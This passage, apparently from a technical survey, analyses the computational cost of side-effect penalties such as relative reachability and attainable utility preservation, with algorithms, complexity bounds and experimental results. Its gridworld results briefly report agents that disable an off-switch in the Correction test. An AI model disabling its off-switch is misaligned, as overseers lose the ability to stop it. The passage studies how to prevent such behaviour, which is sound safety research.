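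One part of the penalty does involve a fixed policy: the inaction rollout, in which the agent does nothing from the current state onwards. Let P₀ be the transition matrix for doing nothing. If the rollout averages over random outcomes, then the rollout values for all targets are

RV = (1 − γ)(I − γP₀)⁻¹ R,

where R is the table of optimal reachability values. A program can factorise I − γP₀ once and use the factors for every column of R. Delayed effects thus add relatively little to the work, even in a stochastic model.

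### Solving a block of targets together

Targets that need different policies can still share the reading of the model. A program can process 100 targets at a time as follows.

1. It creates a table with a row for each state and a column for each of the 100 targets. Each target's own entry in its column is 1, and all other entries are 0.
2. For each state and action, it reads the three successors and their probabilities once. It then computes the weighted sum of the successors' rows, which gives the expected value of that action for all 100 targets.
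3. It compares the five resulting rows column by column, keeps the largest number in each column and multiplies it by γ. It resets each target's own entry to 1.
4. After about 460 sweeps, it computes the loss for each target and each pair of states that the penalty compares, and adds it to a running total for that pair.
5. It discards the table and starts on the next 100 targets.

The maximum in step 3 may select a different action in every column, so each target keeps its own policy.

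Gargiani and colleagues arrange their computation similarly for a single reward. They stack the transition probabilities for all states and actions into one tall matrix and multiply it by the vector of values, then choose the best action in each state. Replacing the vector with a table of 100 columns turns this into the block method.

The running totals take up little memory. Suppose one of the five actions is the no-op. Each of the other four has three outcomes to compare with the no-op's three, so there are at most 36 pairs per state. For 10,000 states this is 360,000 totals, which take up 2.9 megabytes, while the full reachability table would take up 800 megabytes. Adding up the losses takes 3.6 billion steps, about half a per cent of the work of computing the values.

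The other saving is in data movement. The next table shows how much data is moved in one sweep of 100 targets in a model with a million states, assuming 12 bytes per transition and 8 bytes per value.

| | One target at a time | Block of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Transition data read | 18 gigabytes | 0.18 gigabytes |
| Values read and written, at least | 1.6 gigabytes | 1.6 gigabytes |
| Multiply-adds | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |

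The total amount of data falls by a factor of 11. Larger blocks would help little, because most of the remaining data are values. The saving is smaller at 10,000 states, where the transition data take up only 1.8 megabytes and fit in a processor's fast cache memory.

Blocks also suit graphics processors (GPUs), which work best when they read long runs of adjacent numbers. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains (Extended Version)* that the usual ways of storing transitions cause irregular memory access, which is hard to run efficiently on a GPU. With blocks, the program still jumps from one successor to another, but each jump retrieves 100 adjacent values instead of one. Li and colleagues instead replace the stored transitions with operations on large, regular arrays. Their method computes the probability of reaching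 a goal within a set number of steps in a model without choices, so it would apply to a fixed policy but not to the optimal values.

Handling targets in blocks of 100 doesn't reduce the number of multiply-adds, and may increase it. A program that handles one target at a time can skip states whose values haven't changed, but one that handles a block has to update a state's whole row if any of the 100 columns needs updating.

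### Measured speeds

Recent solvers can handle a single reward function in models with millions of states. Gargiani and colleagues ran theirs on 32 processor cores. *MDPax* (Farrington, Wong and colleagues, 2025) runs on one consumer graphics card and computes each successor state when needed instead of storing the transition matrix.

| Solver | Problem | Number of states | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
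| Gargiani and colleagues | Controlling an epidemic | About 1 million | Under 10 seconds |
| Gargiani and colleagues | Finding the way through a maze | About 1 million | Under 1.6 minutes |
| Gargiani and colleagues | Balancing a pendulum | Millions | Under 1 hour |
| Farrington and colleagues | Managing perishable stock | Over 16 million | Under 3.5 hours |

On the stock problem, an earlier program running on an ordinary processor had failed to converge within a week. The epidemic and maze problems have about the same number of states and the same discount factor, but the maze takes up to ten times as long. The number of states alone is therefore a poor guide to the running time. At 1.6 minutes per target, solving the maze for each of its million cells would take three years. (The maze is deterministic, so breadth-first search would be much faster there.)

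Parallel hardware helps little with small models. *GPU-Accelerated Dynamic Programming for Multistage Stochastic Energy Storage Arbitrage* (2025) compares a GPU with an ordinary processor on deciding when to charge and discharge a battery over a year. With 41 states and 22 actions, the GPU was 1.4 times as fast. With 10,001 states and 203 actions, it was 115 times as fast, taking 87 seconds instead of 2 hours and 46 minutes. Farrington and colleagues warn that their program may be slower than an ordinary one on small and medium-sized models, because compiling it and moving data to the GPU take time.

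Solving many targets together gives the hardware more work at once, so a block could use a GPU well even if the model is small. TolgaOk's *Jaxdp* already supports this kind of computation, running dynamic programming for many models or many sets of initial values at the same time. Different blocks are also independent. Gargiani and colleagues estimate that 95 per cent of their program can run in parallel, which limits the speed-up for a single problem to about 20-fold, however many cores they use. That limit doesn't apply to a computer cluster that gives each core its own targets.

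None of these measurements is for a block of reachability targets, but the amount of data moved gives a rough estimate of the running time. A million states would need 10,000 blocks of 100 targets, with 460 sweeps each. On a graphics card that moves 300 gigabytes per second, this would take about 8 hours if the card fetched each value only once per sweep, and about 55 hours if it fetched a value every time it used it. Exact relative reachability for a million states therefore looks feasible if someone can write down the model.

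### Keeping a block sound

Value iteration from zero gives a lower bound for every column of the block. The simplest upper bound adds γ^(k+1) to each value after k sweeps, which requires no extra computation. Interval iteration gives a tighter upper bound but doubles the work, because it also updates a second table that starts from 1 everywhere. The values in this table never fall below the true values, because raising a successor's value never lowers the result of an update. The true values therefore stay between the two tables, and the program can stop at any time with sound bounds.

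Kohlen and colleagues proved interval iteration correct in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, and extended the proof to the low-level code that runs. The mathematical argument applies to each column of a block separately, but the proof about the code covers only their implementation, so a GPU version would need a new code proof.

The program also needs a different stopping rule. The version of interval iteration in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* stops when the bounds are close at the initial state. An impact penalty compares states throughout the model, so the bounds have to be close at every state.

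A verifier can sometimes reject an action without solving for every target. No target can contribute a negative loss, so once the lower bounds on the losses add up to more than the limit allows, the remaining targets can't change the result. Approving an action takes longer because each unsolved target might contribute a loss of 1. With a limit of 0.05, the verifier must solve for at least 95 per cent of the targets. Sampling a few thousand targets takes far less computation, but gives a statistical guarantee instead of a certain one.

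### End components

Without discounting, value iteration can stop too early, as in the five-state example in the first section. *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues) presents a family of small models on which even methods that are exact in theory, such as policy iteration and linear programming, give wrong answers in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

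The no-op causes a further problem for upper bounds in almost any model of an impact penalty. In the earlier example, a jump succeeds one time in ten and otherwise ends in a pit, and an agent that does nothing stays at the edge. The true probability of reaching the far side is 0.1, and the program can set the value of the pit to 0 because a search of the graph finds no way out. But the upper bound at the edge starts at 1, and each update takes the larger of 0.1, for jumping, and the old upper bound, for doing nothing, so it stays at 1 forever. With γ = 0.99, doing nothing multiplies the old bound by 0.99 each time, so the bound falls to the correct 0.099 after 231 sweeps.

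The same thing happens wherever the agent can keep returning to the same states. An end component is a set of states, with a choice of actions in each, that lets the agent stay in the set forever and get from any state in it to any other. It is maximal if no larger end component contains it. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes that end components often leave the upper bound at its trivial value of 1. The remedy is to merge each maximal end component into a single state and keep only the actions that lead out of it. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) explains that this leaves the maximal reachability probabilities unchanged. In the example, the merge removes the option to stand still at the edge, and the upper bound drops to 0.1 in one update.

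For relative reachability, merging also reduces the number of values to compute. If two starting states belong to the same end component, the agent can go from one to the other with probability 1 before heading for any target, so they have the same undiscounted reachability values. If two targets belong to the same end component, an agent that has reached one can go on to the other with probability 1, so every starting state has the same value for both. The program needs to compute only one value for each pair of merged states. The end components do not depend on the target, so the program needs to find them only once. *Efficient GPU Algorithms for Parallel Decomposition of Graphs* (Wijs, Katoen and Bošnački) describes how to find them on a GPU.

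Merging strongly connected components has the same effect in a deterministic world, but it would be wrong here. Suppose the agent can jump back and forth between two ledges, and each jump succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a pit. The ledges are strongly connected, but the reachability value between them is 0.9, and merging them would make it 1.

How much merging saves depends on how moves can fail. In the ten-by-ten room with one box, if each move fails one time in ten and leaves everything unchanged, the agent can try again, so the 9,900 states still merge into nine. If a failed move could instead send the agent sideways, the agent might accidentally push the box against a wall, and the largest component would lose any states where the agent can't avoid that risk.

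### Lower bounds on the work

Merging can't always help, and there is evidence that any algorithm must work through the targets more or less one by one. In *Model and Objective Separation with Conditional Lower Bounds*, Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues (2019) consider k sets of target states and ask from which states there is a single set that the agent can reach with probability 1. Reaching the first set half the time and the second set the other half doesn't count.

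In a deterministic graph, the program combines all the target sets into one and searches backwards from it, which takes linear time. In a stochastic model, combining the sets would give wrong answers. At the junction J, for example, the agent is certain to reach A or B, but it can't be certain of reaching either one in particular.

Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues therefore treat the sets separately, after finding and merging the maximal end components once. For each target set, their algorithm finds the states that have no route to the set and marks them as lost. It then works backwards, marking an action as lost if any of its possible outcomes is lost, and a state outside the target set as lost if all its actions are lost, ignoring actions that only lead back to the same state. The agent can reach the set with probability 1 from any of the remaining states.

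If m is the number of edges in the model's graph, this takes O(km) time plus the time to find the end components, which is at most proportional to m^1.5. The model with 10,000 states has 50,000 edges from states to actions and 150,000 from actions to successors, so m is 200,000. With every state as a target, km is 2 billion and m^1.5 is about 89 million. Finding which targets the agent can reach for certain therefore takes several hundred times less computation than finding all the discounted values.

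They also show that a much faster algorithm would contradict one of two widely believed conjectures.

- The first concerns triangles, meaning three vertices of a graph with edges leading round from one to the next. The conjecture is that no combinatorial algorithm, meaning one that avoids fast matrix multiplication, can detect a triangle among n vertices in O(n^(3−ε)) time for any ε > 0. If it holds, no combinatorial algorithm can answer the reachability question in O((k·n²)^(1−ε)) time. This bound is for dense models, in which m is proportional to n².
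- The second concerns two lists of N short strings of zeros and ones. The conjecture is that no algorithm can decide in O(N^(2−ε)) time whether some string from the first list and some string from the second have no position where both contain a 1. It follows from the strong exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve logical satisfiability problems. If it holds, no algorithm of any kind can answer the reachability question in O((km)^(1−ε)) time. This bound already applies to sparse models.

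Neither bound rules out savings by a constant or logarithmic factor.

The triangle proof turns any graph into a stochastic model with four copies of the graph's vertices. From the start s, the agent moves to any vertex in the first copy, then follows edges of the graph from each copy to the next. When it arrives at a vertex v in the fourth copy, a coin toss sends it either to a final state g_v or back to v in the first copy. To reach g_a with probability 1, the agent must never arrive at any vertex other than a in the fourth copy, because the coin toss might then trap it in the wrong final state. So whenever the coin toss sends it back to a in the first copy, it has to return to a in exactly three steps. This is possible only if a is part of a triangle.

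The theorem is about target sets, while relative reachability uses single states. The lower bounds still apply to single states, because each target set in both proofs is a single final state. Other target sets could be handled by adding an exit state for each set, which the agent can choose to enter from any member of the set. If the agent gets this choice before any random move happens, it can enter the exit state with probability 1 exactly when it can reach the set with probability 1.

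The theorem is also about certainty, while the penalty measures losses of any size, but the triangle construction can be adapted to cover these losses. If a is not part of a triangle, the agent can reach g_a from s with probability at most 2/3. The adaptation adds a state c from which the agent can choose any v and reach g_v with probability exactly 2/3. With s as the baseline and c as the current state, the average loss over the final states is zero if the graph has no triangle and positive if it has one. A combinatorial algorithm that computed this one penalty in O(n^(3−ε)) time would therefore contradict the conjecture. The difficulty remains with discounting. At γ = 0.99, the value of g_a from s is 0.915 if a is part of a triangle and at most 0.618 if it isn't, so the value of g_v from c only needs to lie between the two. In a deterministic model, by contrast, two forward searches are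 enough for any one penalty.

A closely related problem is to check whether the agent still has all its options. *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* (2018) calls this the coverage problem and asks whether the agent can reach each of k target sets from a given start, with a separate plan for each. Solving it again takes linear time in graphs and O(km) time plus the end-component computation in stochastic models, with matching conditional lower bounds. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) also considers finding all the starting states from which the agent can reach every target set, which is closer to what computing a penalty requires.

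All these lower bounds are for exact answers. In the adapted construction, a single triangle may raise the average loss by only 1/k, or 0.0001 with 10,000 targets. An algorithm that estimates the penalty to within 0.01 could fail to detect that increase, so the bounds do not rule out much faster approximations.

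## Attainable utility with thirty auxiliary rewards, and with one

The block method reduces the computation needed for each target, but a program still has to solve for every one of them. AUP saves work by letting its designer choose the number of value functions. Turner and colleagues used 30 in their gridworlds in 2019 and one in the much larger SafeLife worlds in 2020. With so few, an agent can learn the values from experience, without an explicit model. The amount of work then depends largely on whether the agent can learn the values for every auxiliary reward from the same experience.

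### One stream of experience for thirty tables

In the gridworlds, Turner and colleagues keep a table of Q-values for each auxiliary reward and fill the tables by Q-learning. When the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, the program updates one entry in every table:

Q_i(s, a) ← Q_i(s, a) + α · (R_i(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of Q_i(s′, a′) − Q_i(s, a)).

The learning rate α sets how far the old entry moves towards the new estimate. The experiments use α = 1, so the new estimate replaces the old entry. Suppose one auxiliary reward gives 0.2 for the step and its best entry in s′ is 10, while another gives 0.9 and its best entry in s′ is 40. With γ = 0.996, the program updates both rewards' tables after this one step, and the new entries are 0.2 + 0.996 × 10 = 10.16 and 0.9 + 0.996 × 40 = 40.74.

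The same loop also updates a table for the penalised task reward, using the current auxiliary tables to compute the penalty.

One stream of experience is enough because Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that the update uses the best action in s′, whatever the agent does there next. An agent heading for its goal therefore also collects data about rewards for which other behavior would be better. In these experiments an agent trains for 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps, or up to 120,000 steps. With 31 tables, that makes up to 3.7 million table updates, which a computer can do in seconds. A robot that took one step per second would need 33 hours for 120,000 steps, and 43 days for 31 separate training runs of that length.

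Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, bound the number of episodes an agent needs to learn N tasks from shared experience. The agent first explores without any reward, favouring actions that may lead to states it has seldom visited. Their algorithm then uses the record of that exploration to find a good policy for each task. The bound is proportional to the sum of log N and a logarithmic term that is present even for a single task. For 50 states, 5 actions, 6,000 episodes of 20 steps and a 1 per cent chance of failure, going from one task to 30 raises the bound by about 16 per cent, whereas 30 separate runs would need 30 times as many episodes as one. If the reward functions are known exactly, as they are in AUP, another bound applies that doesn't depend on N.

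These bounds concern how well the policies perform from the starting state. AUP needs accurate Q-values wherever the agent goes, including values for actions that no good policy would take. Zhang and colleagues guarantee a number of visits to each state that scales with the square of the highest probability of reaching it. A state that the agent can reach with a probability of at most 1 per cent is therefore guaranteed 10,000 times fewer visits than one it can always reach, and its Q-values may stay inaccurate for a long time.

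A program can also learn more from each step by doing more computation. Q-learning moves information back one transition at a time, so a reward at the end of a corridor affects the values at the start only after several passes. For their own tests of attainable utility, Krakovna and colleagues stored every transition the agent had seen and, after each new step, updated the values for every reward across all of them. With 30 rewards and 1,000 stored transitions, this takes 30,000 updates per step instead of 30, but the values improve everywhere at once.

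### Results in five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues generate each auxiliary reward by giving every state a random number between 0 and 1. The agent acts at random for the first 4,000 episodes. For the remaining 2,000, it takes a random action one time in five and otherwise takes the action that looks best under the penalised reward. Learning curves are averages over 50 trials, each with new auxiliary rewards.

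The next table compares an ordinary Q-learning agent with two AUP agents and a relative reachability agent. The "AUP with planning" agent uses the learned auxiliary Q-values and looks nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world.

| World | Side effect to avoid | No penalty | AUP, learned only | AUP with planning | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner | fails | passes | passes | passes |
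| Damage | Bumping into a person | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | fails | fails | passes | fails |
| Offset | Saving a vase, then putting it back on the belt | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | passes | passes | passes | passes |

The learned-only agent fails in Correction because it compares Q-values only one step ahead. After one step of doing nothing, a policy that maximises an auxiliary reward could still disable the switch, so doing nothing has almost the same auxiliary value as disabling it now. If the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1. Comparison with an agent that does shut down would make the penalty 250 at γ = 0.996. The planning agent solves this with an inaction rollout, which requires a model.

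This version of relative reachability fails because it compares the world with one in which the agent had never acted and counts only losses, not because of the number of value functions. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests with AUP's baseline and absolute value.

Attainable utility needed fewer auxiliary rewards than one might expect, and five random ones were enough in Options. None of the five involves crates, so if their optimal values were unrelated, a designer would have to draw a very large number of rewards to find one that penalised this side effect. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal values for different rewards are correlated, because an action that traps the agent or an object makes many goals harder at once.

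Dividing the penalty by the total of the auxiliary Q-values for doing nothing also keeps its size from depending much on the number of rewards. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the scaled penalty is 1. If the designer multiplies the penalty by λ, the agent receives 1 − λ for reaching the goal. At the default λ of 0.67 it gains 0.33, but above λ = 1 it never finishes the task, however many auxiliary rewards there are.

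### Discount factors close to 1

The best discount factor γ in Options was about 0.996. At low values of γ, the auxiliary Q-values depend mostly on rewards in the nearest few cells, so the penalty discourages ordinary movement. Performance also fell when γ was closer to 1, because the auxiliary Q-values became harder to learn.

Raising γ makes the problem harder partly because rewards further ahead start to matter. Value iteration needs about four times as many sweeps at γ = 0.999 as at 0.996. A learning agent needs even more updates because it makes them only along the paths it takes.

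The penalty is also a small difference between large numbers. If the agent can undo a move with one further step, the move changes the optimal value of any reward between 0 and 1 by at most 1, however close γ is to 1. But the values can reach 250 at γ = 0.996 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999, so the program must compute values up to four times as large with the same absolute accuracy to tell a harmless step from a harmful one.

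In a world with random outcomes, the program must also average out chance. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, prove that the number of samples Q-learning needs for an error of at most ε in every Q-value grows as

|S| · |A| / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²),

apart from logarithmic factors. Going from γ = 0.996 to 0.999 multiplies this by 4⁴ = 256. They also construct a world with four states and two actions in which Q-learning really does need a number of samples proportional to 1/((1 − γ)⁴ ε²), so a better proof could not remove the fourth power. Methods that first estimate the transition probabilities and then compute the values need only the third power, a factor of 64 for the same change in γ. Such a method would suit AUP, because one estimated model serves every auxiliary reward.

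The gridworlds are deterministic, so chance does not contribute to the decline there. The method fails at γ = 1 because an agent that can collect a positive reward forever has an infinite total. Krakovna and colleagues left undiscounted attainable utility out of their experiments because it did not converge.

### One auxiliary reward in SafeLife

SafeLife is based on the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid comes alive or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent walks through the grid, creating and destroying cells. Its task might be to build grey patterns in marked areas or to remove red cells. Green cells don't affect its reward. The side-effect score measures how much their final arrangement differs from what it would have been without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4 points to this score.

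The random rewards from the gridworlds are unusable here. They give every state its own independent number, so a neural network can't use the rewards an agent has seen to predict the rest. In a SafeLife world of a billion states, an agent would see at most a thousandth of the rewards in a million steps.

Turner and colleagues therefore obtain the auxiliary reward from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Theirs compresses each view of the world into a single number. Training has three stages:

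1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps to collect images, and the autoencoder learns to compress them. Its output becomes the auxiliary reward.
2. A Q-network learns to predict how much of this reward the agent can collect, over a million steps.
3. The Q-network stays fixed while the agent learns its task for 3.9 million steps, with a penalty whose weight rises gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

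Training with AUP took 5 million steps in total, the same as training without a penalty using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A run took 8 hours on one graphics processor with AUP and 6 hours with plain PPO. Much of the extra time was spent preparing images for the autoencoder and the Q-network.

The table gives AUP's results relative to plain PPO on the four tasks.

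| Task | Goal | Side effects, PPO = 100 | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | Build grey patterns | 28 | Higher |
| prune-still-easy | Remove red cells | About 75 | About the same |
| append-still | Build grey patterns among more green cells | 63 | Lower |
| append-spawn | Build grey patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39 | 11 per cent higher |

These reductions are large, given that nobody chose the reward with green cells in mind. A simpler penalty on every cell that differs from the starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP on prune-still-easy and append-still, but usually kept the agent from earning any reward on append-spawn. Replacing the autoencoder with a random weighting of the image's pixels nearly halved side effects on append-spawn but made no difference on prune-still-easy.

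The test was favourable in some ways. Turner and colleagues evaluated each agent on the same eight levels it had trained on, and side effects tended to increase when agents trained on more levels. They also used γ = 0.97, at which a reward 100 steps ahead counts for less than 5 per cent of its value. This makes the Q-network easier to train, but effects that take hundreds of steps to appear barely change the penalty.

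### Two, four and eight rewards, and the price of thirty

Turner and colleagues also tried 2, 4 and 8 auxiliary rewards on append-still-easy. In the gridworlds, more rewards had meant fewer side effects, but here the results with 4 or 8 were poor and no better than with one. They found this surprising and did not explain it.

The design of the test may account for the lack of improvement. While they varied the number of rewards, they kept the autoencoder's output at one number. By their description, the eight rewards would then all have been that same number, or at most that number multiplied by different positive constants. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, so the eight networks would have been learning the same goal eight times. The test therefore gives little evidence about what eight different goals would do. (It remains unclear why the extra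 networks made things worse.)

In a separate comparison, the autoencoder output 4, 16 or 64 numbers, and a random combination of them served as the single auxiliary reward. Side effects mostly increased, probably because the richer rewards were harder to learn. The results support the claim that an auxiliary reward must be learnable more strongly than the claim that one is enough.

Adding rewards also takes much more training here than in the gridworlds. PPO is an on-policy algorithm, so it learns from steps taken by the policy it is currently training. Each auxiliary reward requires its own policy, so it also needs its own million steps. With 30 rewards, training would take 0.1 + 30 + 3.9 = 34 million steps, nearly seven times as many as with plain PPO.

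Plain PPO's recorded time is 1.2 hours per million steps, so training 29 more networks at that speed would take roughly 35 hours and bring the total to about 43. If all of AUP's 2 extra hours came from training the auxiliary network, each additional network would take 3.2 hours and the total would be about 100. The agent would also have to run all 30 networks at every step of its final training. Relative reachability would require one network per target state, which is infeasible. At 1.2 hours each, a billion networks would take about 137,000 years to train on one processor.

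Turner and colleagues propose using off-policy learning, which would let all the auxiliary networks train on the same steps, as the gridworld tables do. The agent would then need the same million steps of experience however many networks it trained, although each network would still need its own training updates.

Later work has done more to apply the method than to answer these questions. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reprints both studies as its opening chapters. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) again uses 30 random rewards and one stream of experience, in seven-by-five grids where the agent can shorten its route by smashing large water vats. In the simplest world, 99.5 per cent of vats survived with the penalty and 4 per cent without it.

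Tong and colleagues change the update so that a Q-value can rise but never fall. This is harmless in a deterministic world, where every new estimate is a return the agent can achieve. If outcomes are random, one lucky result would stay in the table permanently, as with the shortest-path update for reachability. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) avoids learning Q-functions by allowing any numerical score in their place, such as a smaller language model's judgement, so its penalty no longer measures what the agent can still achieve.

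### Sampling targets for relative reachability

Relative reachability can also manage with a small number of value functions, and here there is a guarantee. For one comparison between a baseline and a current state, each target's loss lies between 0 and 1, and the penalty d is the average loss. Suppose a program draws m targets independently and uniformly at random, computes their losses exactly, and averages them to get an estimate d̂. Hoeffding's inequality gives

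P(|d̂ − d| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2mε²).

To keep the probability of failure below δ, it is enough that

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.05 and a failure probability of one in a million, m is 14.51/0.005, or 2,902 targets. The formula doesn't depend on the number of states, so the same sample size works for ten thousand states or ten billion.

This guarantee covers one comparison, which the program must choose without looking at the sample. An agent trained on the estimated penalty does the opposite, because it looks for actions with a low estimate and may find those whose penalty the sample happens to understate. The estimates therefore need to be accurate for every action in every state at once. The probability that at least one of M estimates fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. Replacing δ with δ/M gives

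m ≥ ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²).

The next table keeps the error at 0.05 and the overall failure probability at one in a million, with five actions per state.

| What the guarantee covers | Comparisons | Targets needed |
|---|---|---|
| One penalty | 1 | 2,902 |
| Every state and action, 10,000 states | 50,000 | 5,066 |
| Every state and action, 1 million states | 5 million | 5,987 |
| Every state and action, 1 billion states | 5 billion | 7,369 |
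| Every pair of states, 1 million states | 1 trillion | 8,428 |

The earlier figure of 4,145 targets for a million states allows a failure probability of 1 per cent. The last row matters for the never-acted baseline, which can pair the current state with almost any other. When actions have random outcomes, the program first averages each target's loss over the outcomes, and the result still lies between 0 and 1.

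The program draws the targets once and uses them for every comparison. In the stochastic model with a million states, 5,987 targets would take 11.5 hours at a billion operations per second, while all the targets would take 80 days. In the model with 10,000 states, sampling would save only about half the work.

Halving the error, however, requires four times as many targets. An error of 0.01 for a single penalty takes about 73,000 targets, and an error of 0.001 takes 7.3 million. With a million states, solving for every target takes less computation once the required error falls below about 0.003.

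Sampling error therefore hides an effect confined to a small share of the targets. Suppose a room contains 20 vases, each intact or broken, which makes about a million states. With γ = 1, breaking the first vase makes half of all states unreachable, so the penalty is 1/2. Breaking the second makes half of the remaining states unreachable, for a penalty of 1/4, and the penalty for the k-th vase is 1/2^k. From the fifth vase onwards, the penalty is smaller than the permitted error of 0.05. For the fifteenth, a sample of 2,902 targets has a 92 per cent chance of containing none of the newly unreachable states, in which case the estimated penalty is exactly zero.

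The exact penalty for the fifteenth vase is only 0.00003, so an agent with perfect values would have little reason to spare it either. Sampling makes this weakness of the definition worse by removing even that small penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people care about, which requires someone to choose the weights. If the weights add up to 1 and the program draws targets in proportion to them, Hoeffding's inequality applies unchanged to the weighted average.

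A sample with no losses supports a stronger conclusion than the general formula gives. If more than 0.5 per cent of targets had a positive loss, the chance that 2,902 random targets would include none of them would be less than one in a million. A verifier could therefore put the penalty for a single action, chosen in advance, below 0.005 instead of 0.05. In a world with a million states, that action could still make nearly 5,000 of them unreachable.

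### The designer's own reward

Hoeffding's inequality works for relative reachability because the measure is defined as an average over a complete list of targets. AUP's auxiliary rewards instead stand in for the reward that the designer should have written down, and nobody knows that reward or how to sample from a list that contains it.

Even if the random auxiliary rewards themselves were the population of interest, a sample of thirty would determine the average change in value only to within 0.25 at 95 per cent confidence, with changes rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a single reward, the bound is wider than the whole range. The good results with five rewards or one must therefore come from the correlation between optimal values in those particular worlds.

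Even a perfectly known average would not determine how an action affects the value of one particular reward. Suppose the designer's true reward were drawn from the same distribution as the 30 auxiliary rewards. An action chosen in advance would then have at most a 1 in 31 chance of changing the true reward's value by more than it changes the value of any auxiliary reward. With one auxiliary reward, the chance could be as high as 1 in 2.

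Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, tested this favourable case. An agent acts for ten steps without knowing the true reward, then learns it and pursues it as well as possible. They compared an AUP agent with one without a penalty on 1,000 true rewards, drawn at random in the same way as the auxiliary ones. Both worlds were small enough to compute the auxiliary values by planning instead of learning them.

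| World | True rewards on which AUP did better | Median advantage | Mean advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 780 of 1,000 | 10.27 | 15.59 |
| Damage | 493 of 1,000 | −0.03 | 1.22 |

In Damage, the penalty helped about as often as it didn't, but a few large gains raised the average. Turner and colleagues do not know why the results differ between the two worlds. AUP did far better in both when the true reward was 1 for being at the goal and −2 for causing the side effect, but they note that AUP was designed to pass those tests.

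They also work out what an agent should do in this situation. If the designer reveals the true reward with probability p at each step, the agent should maximise

(1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V_R(s)],

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Here E is the average over the distribution of possible true rewards, and V_R(s) is the optimal value of reward R from state s. The second term gives the agent a reason to keep its options open, much as an impact penalty does. But the result is optimal only on average and only for the assumed distribution, which Turner and colleagues admit is hard to specify. They have not shown that AUP itself solves the problem.

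The distribution matters because people's goals don't look like independent random numbers. In a world with 1,000 states, half of which have an intact vase, suppose the agent can reach every state while the vase is intact, but only the 500 broken-vase states after it breaks. If the agent can stay in any state forever and we ignore travel time, the best policy for a random reward is to go to the reachable state with the highest reward and stay there. The highest of n random numbers between 0 and 1 is n/(n + 1) on average, so breaking the vase lowers the average best reward only from 0.999 to 0.998, even though relative reachability gives a penalty of 1/2 and a designer who wants the vase intact can no longer achieve that goal at all.

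In a world of 40 states, the same calculation gives a change of 0.023. So as the world grows, independent random rewards become both less sensitive and harder to learn. Discounting reduces the loss of sensitivity somewhat, because a distant state is no longer a perfect replacement for a nearby one.

One bound does cover the designer's reward, whatever it is, as long as it lies between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues consider two states, each of which the agent can reach from the other with certainty in k steps. From the worse state, the agent can go to the better one and carry on from there, so it loses at most a factor of γ^k. The two optimal values therefore differ by at most

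(1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.996 and k = 10, this is 9.8 out of a maximum of 250. The same argument applies when the outcome is uncertain. The agent can always try to return from the current state c to the baseline b, so the optimal value for any such reward can fall by at most (1 − R(c; b))/(1 − γ).

The numerator is the unreachability measure, which can be computed from a single reachability value. In the Box environment, where this measure failed, R(c; b) is 0 after any push, so the bound is 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible loss for any reward.

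## Successor features: bounding a new reward from rewards already solved

AUP needs an optimal value function for every auxiliary reward, and so far each new reward has meant solving a new control problem. But rewards often overlap. If a program has already found the best policy for staying warm and the best policy for staying in the light, those policies give some information about a reward for both. Successor features use that information to compute upper and lower bounds on the new reward's optimal values, with a little arithmetic per state instead of hundreds of sweeps.

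### One policy under many rewards

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, consider reward functions that are weighted sums of d fixed features:

r_w(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + w_dφ_d(s, a).

A feature is any number that describes a step, such as how warm the agent's surroundings are. The features stay the same, and each list of weights w gives a different reward. The successor features of a policy π are the expected discounted totals of the features when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π from then on:

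ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ(s₀, a₀) + γφ(s₁, a₁) + γ²φ(s₂, a₂) + …].

The expected total of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected totals, so

Q^π_w(s, a) = w₁ψ₁^π(s, a) + … + w_dψ_d^π(s, a) = w · ψ^π(s, a).

Once a program has computed ψ for a policy, finding that policy's value under any of these rewards takes d multiplications. If each state has its own indicator feature, ψ contains the same discounted visit counts as G, the matrix inverse for a fixed policy.

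Suppose an agent stands in the hall of a house. It can enter one of three rooms, do nothing, or jump through a hatch to a basement landing with two cupboards. It can't climb back up, and every door locks behind it, so it stays forever in whichever room or cupboard it enters. The two features are heat and light.

| Place | Heat | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Hall and landing | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 |
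| Studio | 0 | 1 |
| Conservatory | 0.8 | 0.8 |
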